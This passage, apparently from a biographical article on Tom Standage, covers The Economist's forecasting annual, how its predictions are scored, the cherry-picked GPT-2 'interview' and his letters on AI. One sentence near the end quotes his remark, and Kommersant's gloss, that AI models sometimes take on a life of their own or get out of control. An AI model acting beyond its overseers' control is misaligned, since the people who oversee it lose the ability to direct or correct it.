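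Video has become more important to The Economist than Standage's account of the brand would suggest. In 2015 he was planning a new video venture but thought the medium awkward for The Economist, because viewers cannot skim it and it is hard to keep journalists anonymous on screen. Luke Bradley-Jones, the group's chief executive, now credits video for much of the growth in subscriptions. He told Fischer that subscribers become more likely to stay once they watch Insider. But he helped to launch the series, and its viewers may be keen readers who would have renewed anyway.

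### AI in the apps and his present role

Standage was considering foreign-language editions in 2015. A weekly Economist in Japanese would have been slow to translate and expensive to print, but an app would at least avoid the printing. AI has since made translation easier. The Economist added AI translation to Espresso in 2024, when it judged that the technology had improved enough. In a June 2025 statement quoted by InPublishing, the company said that Espresso offered AI translation into four languages and that more than 65,000 students had free access to the app. The Economist also uses AI in its publishing software and to recommend articles.

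Neither Tobitt's report on the 2025 results nor the company's statement links Standage to this work. He may have had a part in it, given his job and his earlier interest, but there is no good evidence either way.

It is also unclear whether Standage still runs digital strategy, since no firmly dated source gives him that role after 2020. Luke Bradley-Jones became president of The Economist in August 2024 and led its commercial strategy for video and audio, according to *Economist president Luke Bradley-Jones to become group CEO* (Tobitt, 2026). Standage worked on new models for video in 2015, so their responsibilities may have overlapped, but the appointment does not show that Standage gave his up.

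## Editing The World Ahead: how the forecasts are made and checked

The Economist has published the annual now called The World Ahead every November since 1986, according to *Иран, бунт против ИИ, Тайвань и «Оземпик»* (2026), an article on the Russian news site RuNews24. Standage took over from Daniel Franklin with the 2021 edition, which still had the old title, The World in 2021. The World Ahead was then the name of a monthly podcast, which Standage was already presenting in late 2019, according to the programme notes in The Economist's *The world ahead* (2019). The annual took the podcast's name with the 2022 edition.

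### How an issue comes together

The annual has the same sections as the weekly, and each keeps its space whatever happens elsewhere. Standage told Sutcliffe that on a daily newspaper, a celebrity story can push out a foreign one. For the annual, he asks the section editors and their correspondents what they expect to matter in their fields, and their answers become the articles. He relies on colleagues for subjects he does not follow closely, such as politics in sub-Saharan Africa. When he ran Technology Quarterly, by contrast, he picked whatever interested him.

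He and his colleagues also invite people from finance, business and politics to contribute. Some articles are about trends the writers expect to continue, while others introduce a person or an idea. "What if?" items, of about 100 words each, cover unlikely events that would matter a great deal. In his editor's letter, *Tom Standage's ten trends to watch in 2025* (2024), Standage described the 2025 edition's "Wild cards" section of improbable events, which included a devastating solar storm, the discovery of lost ancient texts and another global pandemic.

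Items like these may help readers to think, but the editors can hardly get them wrong. They have already called the event improbable, so nobody can blame them if it doesn't happen, and if it does, they can show that they mentioned it.

The contents list in The Economist's *The World Ahead 2024* begins with Standage's letter, followed by leaders on democracy, the Middle East, Ukraine and other subjects. Of these, only the letter is certainly his work.

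In 2020 Standage was also in charge of The World If, a separate annual published in July. Its writers produced Economist reports that had supposedly "fallen out of the future". That year they set many of them in a changing climate, between 2022 and 2050. One described the rise of a carbon-storage industry in the 2040s, when the oil companies had become businesses that take carbon dioxide out of the air and bury it. The writers were working out what might follow from an assumption and did not claim that any of it would happen, so it would make little sense to judge The World If by whether its scenarios came true.

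### Marking the predictions

Every year, the editor of the annual has to write a box assessing the previous edition's predictions. Standage's first box covered The World in 2020, which had gone on sale in November 2019, and he told Sutcliffe that the exercise was "chastening".

The 2020 edition had some successes. It tipped Keir Starmer to become leader of the Labour Party after the coming British election, and correctly predicted the result of Taiwan's election in January. It expected American politicians to take notice of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. It also named the game Fortnite as a contender for the nearest thing to a metaverse, a shared virtual world from science fiction. Travis Scott and other musicians then gave concerts inside the game.

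The Starmer prediction was a good call, because the annual appeared before Labour lost the December 2019 election and before Jeremy Corbyn said he would step down. The Taiwan prediction was easier, since President Tsai Ing-wen already had a large lead in the polls. The writers noticed a trend early with TikTok, which a few senators had started to worry about. The Fortnite prediction came true partly because of the event the writers missed, as lockdowns left people with few other places to meet.

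That event was the pandemic, and it spoiled most of the other forecasts. The writers had expected a shaky economy, but it suffered its biggest contraction since the Depression. They had also expected America and China to quarrel over Chinese exports, "but not of the viral variety", as Standage put it.

It is hard to say how much blame they deserve. Scientists had warned of a pandemic for years, but nobody could say when it would come. If a pandemic on that scale happens about once in 50 years, a forecaster would give it a 2% chance in any particular year and would be right to leave it out of a list of things to expect. It would still be an excellent subject for a "What if?" item.

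Standage's letter for 2026 had a similar gap. In *Tom Standage’s ten trends to watch in 2026* (2025), he expected the wars in Ukraine, Sudan and Myanmar to grind on and hoped that the peace in Gaza would hold, but he did not mention Iran. A year later, he put the aftermath of America's war with Iran second on his list for 2027, which appears in The Economist's *Diese 10 Trends werden unsere Welt im Jahr 2027 kennzeichnen* (2026), a German version of his letter. Other contributors to the 2026 edition may have raised the possibility of war with Iran.

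The yearly box is more than many publications offer, but it is far from a rigorous test. The editor chooses which predictions to discuss. Most of the predictions have no probability attached, so nobody can calculate whether the annual does better than a well-informed guess.

In his letter for 2024, Standage put Donald Trump's chance of regaining the presidency at one in three. Forecasters often score such estimates by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Trump won, so Standage's estimate scores (1 − 1/3)², or about 0.44, where 0 is perfect. An estimate of 50% would have scored 0.25. One result proves very little, since events with a one-in-three chance should happen a third of the time. Judging him or his colleagues would take dozens of such estimates.

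Standage also thought the result might be extremely close, with tens of thousands of people in the swing states deciding it. In the next year's letter he called Trump's victory "sweeping".

Some people do make numerical forecasts in bulk. Researchers working with the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that a small group of amateurs, whom they named superforecasters, predicted world events consistently better than others. The annual has published estimates from Good Judgment, a company that Tetlock co-founded to sell their forecasts. In January 2023 the podcast covered superforecasters and looked back at the predictions for 2022, according to The Economist's programme notes. The presenters asked how forecasters can allow for irrational leaders, presumably with Vladimir Putin in mind. The 2022 edition came out about three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By the time Standage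 wrote his letter for 2023, *Ten trends to watch in the coming year*, the war had replaced the pandemic as the main force shaping the near future.

### The interview with GPT-2

The World in 2020 also included forecasts from GPT-2, a model that takes a piece of text and produces words that might plausibly come next. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Standage "interviewed" the model for the science and technology pages and presented a version of the interview on the podcast.

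The interview had been published by 26 November 2019, when a blog post, *Can Artificial Intelligence Predict the Future?* (2019), reproduced some of the questions. Standage asked which technologies were worth watching, how worried people should be about their jobs, whether fake news written by AI threatened democracy, and what Trump's chances of re-election were. He introduced the answers as "unedited".

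The article ended with a link to a Medium post, dated 9 December, in which Standage explained his method. Brendan Dixon, a software architect, quoted from the post in Mind Matters' *Did the Economist Really “Interview” an AI?*. Standage had found that GPT-2 did not give very relevant answers if he typed in only a question. This is unsurprising, because the program continues text, and on a web page a question may well be followed by another question. The prompt therefore had to contain more than the question. He generated five responses to each question and published the one he found most "coherent, interesting or amusing", without altering the wording.

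Dixon thought the label "unedited" was dishonest. He argued that readers would take it to mean a straightforward conversation, when Standage had picked the answers that happened to make sense. Dixon was writing for a centre that promotes a belief in human exceptionalism, so he had a motive to play down the machine's abilities. But Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, made a similar complaint in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient. He pointed out that for every answer printed, there were four that readers never saw, and concluded that the coherence came from the reporter.

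Dixon was right about the label. Choosing one answer in five is a form of editing, and a sentence in the introduction would have been enough to explain it. But "dishonest" is too harsh, because Standage himself published the evidence against him. In the same post, he wrote that GPT-2 "doesn't actually understand anything" and that it predicted the future no better than a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. His explanation did come late, in a post dated at least 13 days after the interview appeared, and it was easy to miss.

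Imtiaz Hussain, a dean at Independent University, Bangladesh, took the forecasts seriously. In *AI vs human predictions*, published in The Financial Express in January 2020, he praised the model's "relative neutrality". He thought its answer on the presidential election might be the boldest prediction anyone had yet made.

GPT-2's answer was that Trump would lose. By the end of the year, Standage told Sutcliffe that GPT-2 had been "spot on". He said it had also predicted volatility in the world economy and big changes in China, and so had done better than the human forecasters. He found this funny because futurologists like to predict that machines will take everybody's jobs, and perhaps they should have worried about their own. He stressed that the interview was a joke.

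Hussain wrote his column some nine months before the election, which confirms that Standage did not embellish the story afterwards. But GPT-2's success is less impressive than it sounds. Volatility and big changes in China are safe predictions in almost any year, and the model failed to predict the pandemic, and so did the humans.

Even the prediction about Trump was partly Standage's own. Marcus found that GPT-2's answers varied wildly from one attempt to the next. If each of the five responses was equally likely to have Trump winning or losing, there was a 15 in 16 chance that both outcomes appeared among them, and Standage would have had to choose between them. The real odds are unknown, and he was looking for good answers rather than accurate ones. But he follows politics for a living, so his sense of what was plausible probably affected which answers he found coherent.

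### AI in his letters, 2024 to 2027

Standage comments directly on AI in his letters in the annual, where he introduces ten trends in a few sentences each. The lists partly reflect the ideas of colleagues whose articles he is introducing, but he signs the letters.

In the letter for 2024, Standage expected a fiercer debate over how to regulate AI, including whether talk of "existential risk", the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, was a decoy that helped the established companies. He did not take a side on that question. He mentioned worries about jobs and election meddling, but predicted that AI's biggest actual effect would be "faster coding". That was a good prediction, and more specific than most of what he has written about AI since.

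In the 2025 letter Standage called the spending of more than $1trn on AI data centres the "biggest gamble in business history". Companies were still unsure how to use the technology and adoption was low, though he suspected that many workers were using it in secret. He asked whether investors would lose their nerve or AI would prove worthwhile through new drugs and "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks on their own.

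A year later, Standage wrote that spending on AI might be hiding weakness elsewhere in the American economy, and that a crash could do wide damage. He compared AI with railways, electricity and the internet to argue that a burst bubble would not make it worthless. He also predicted that concern about AI's effect on jobs would deepen, especially for graduates. This is compatible with his earlier scepticism about mass job losses, because people can become more worried even if the jobs don't disappear.

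He often predicts debate and concern about AI, much as he looks in his books at how people react to a new machine. Such forecasts are often right, but they are hard to score because he does not say how much concern would make them correct. He mostly asks questions about whether the investment in AI will pay off, which is harder to predict.

The Economist presented The World Ahead 2027 on 17 November 2026, according to Periódico Zócalo's *The Economist vaticina un 2027 marcado por Trump, IA y deuda* (2026). Fayn's *The Economist'e göre 2027'ye damga vuracak 10 gelişme* (2026), a Turkish report published the same day, lists a reaction against AI among the ten trends. Mark's *Economist 2027 front cover just released* (2026), an English summary, mentions financial risks, cyberattacks and growing public resistance. The summary is in a social media user's words, so it is only a rough guide to Standage's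 argument.

Standage opens the letter by comparing the present to science fiction. "Modern life can feel like being in a sci-fi story," The Economist wrote in a post promoting the list, which Mark reproduces. In the German version, Standage observes that a rocket tycoon has become the world's first trillionaire, taxis drive themselves and AI sometimes takes on a life of its own. The Russian daily Kommersant put the last point more strongly in its summary, *The Economist спрогнозировал главные события 2027 года* (2026), writing that AI models are getting out of control.

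In his 2016 special report, Standage gave most of the space on this subject to researchers who thought runaway AI belonged in science fiction. He now lists AI's occasional independence among the things that have moved from science fiction into ordinary life. But the remark is one short sentence in a playful introduction and gives little idea of how dangerous he thinks such behaviour is.
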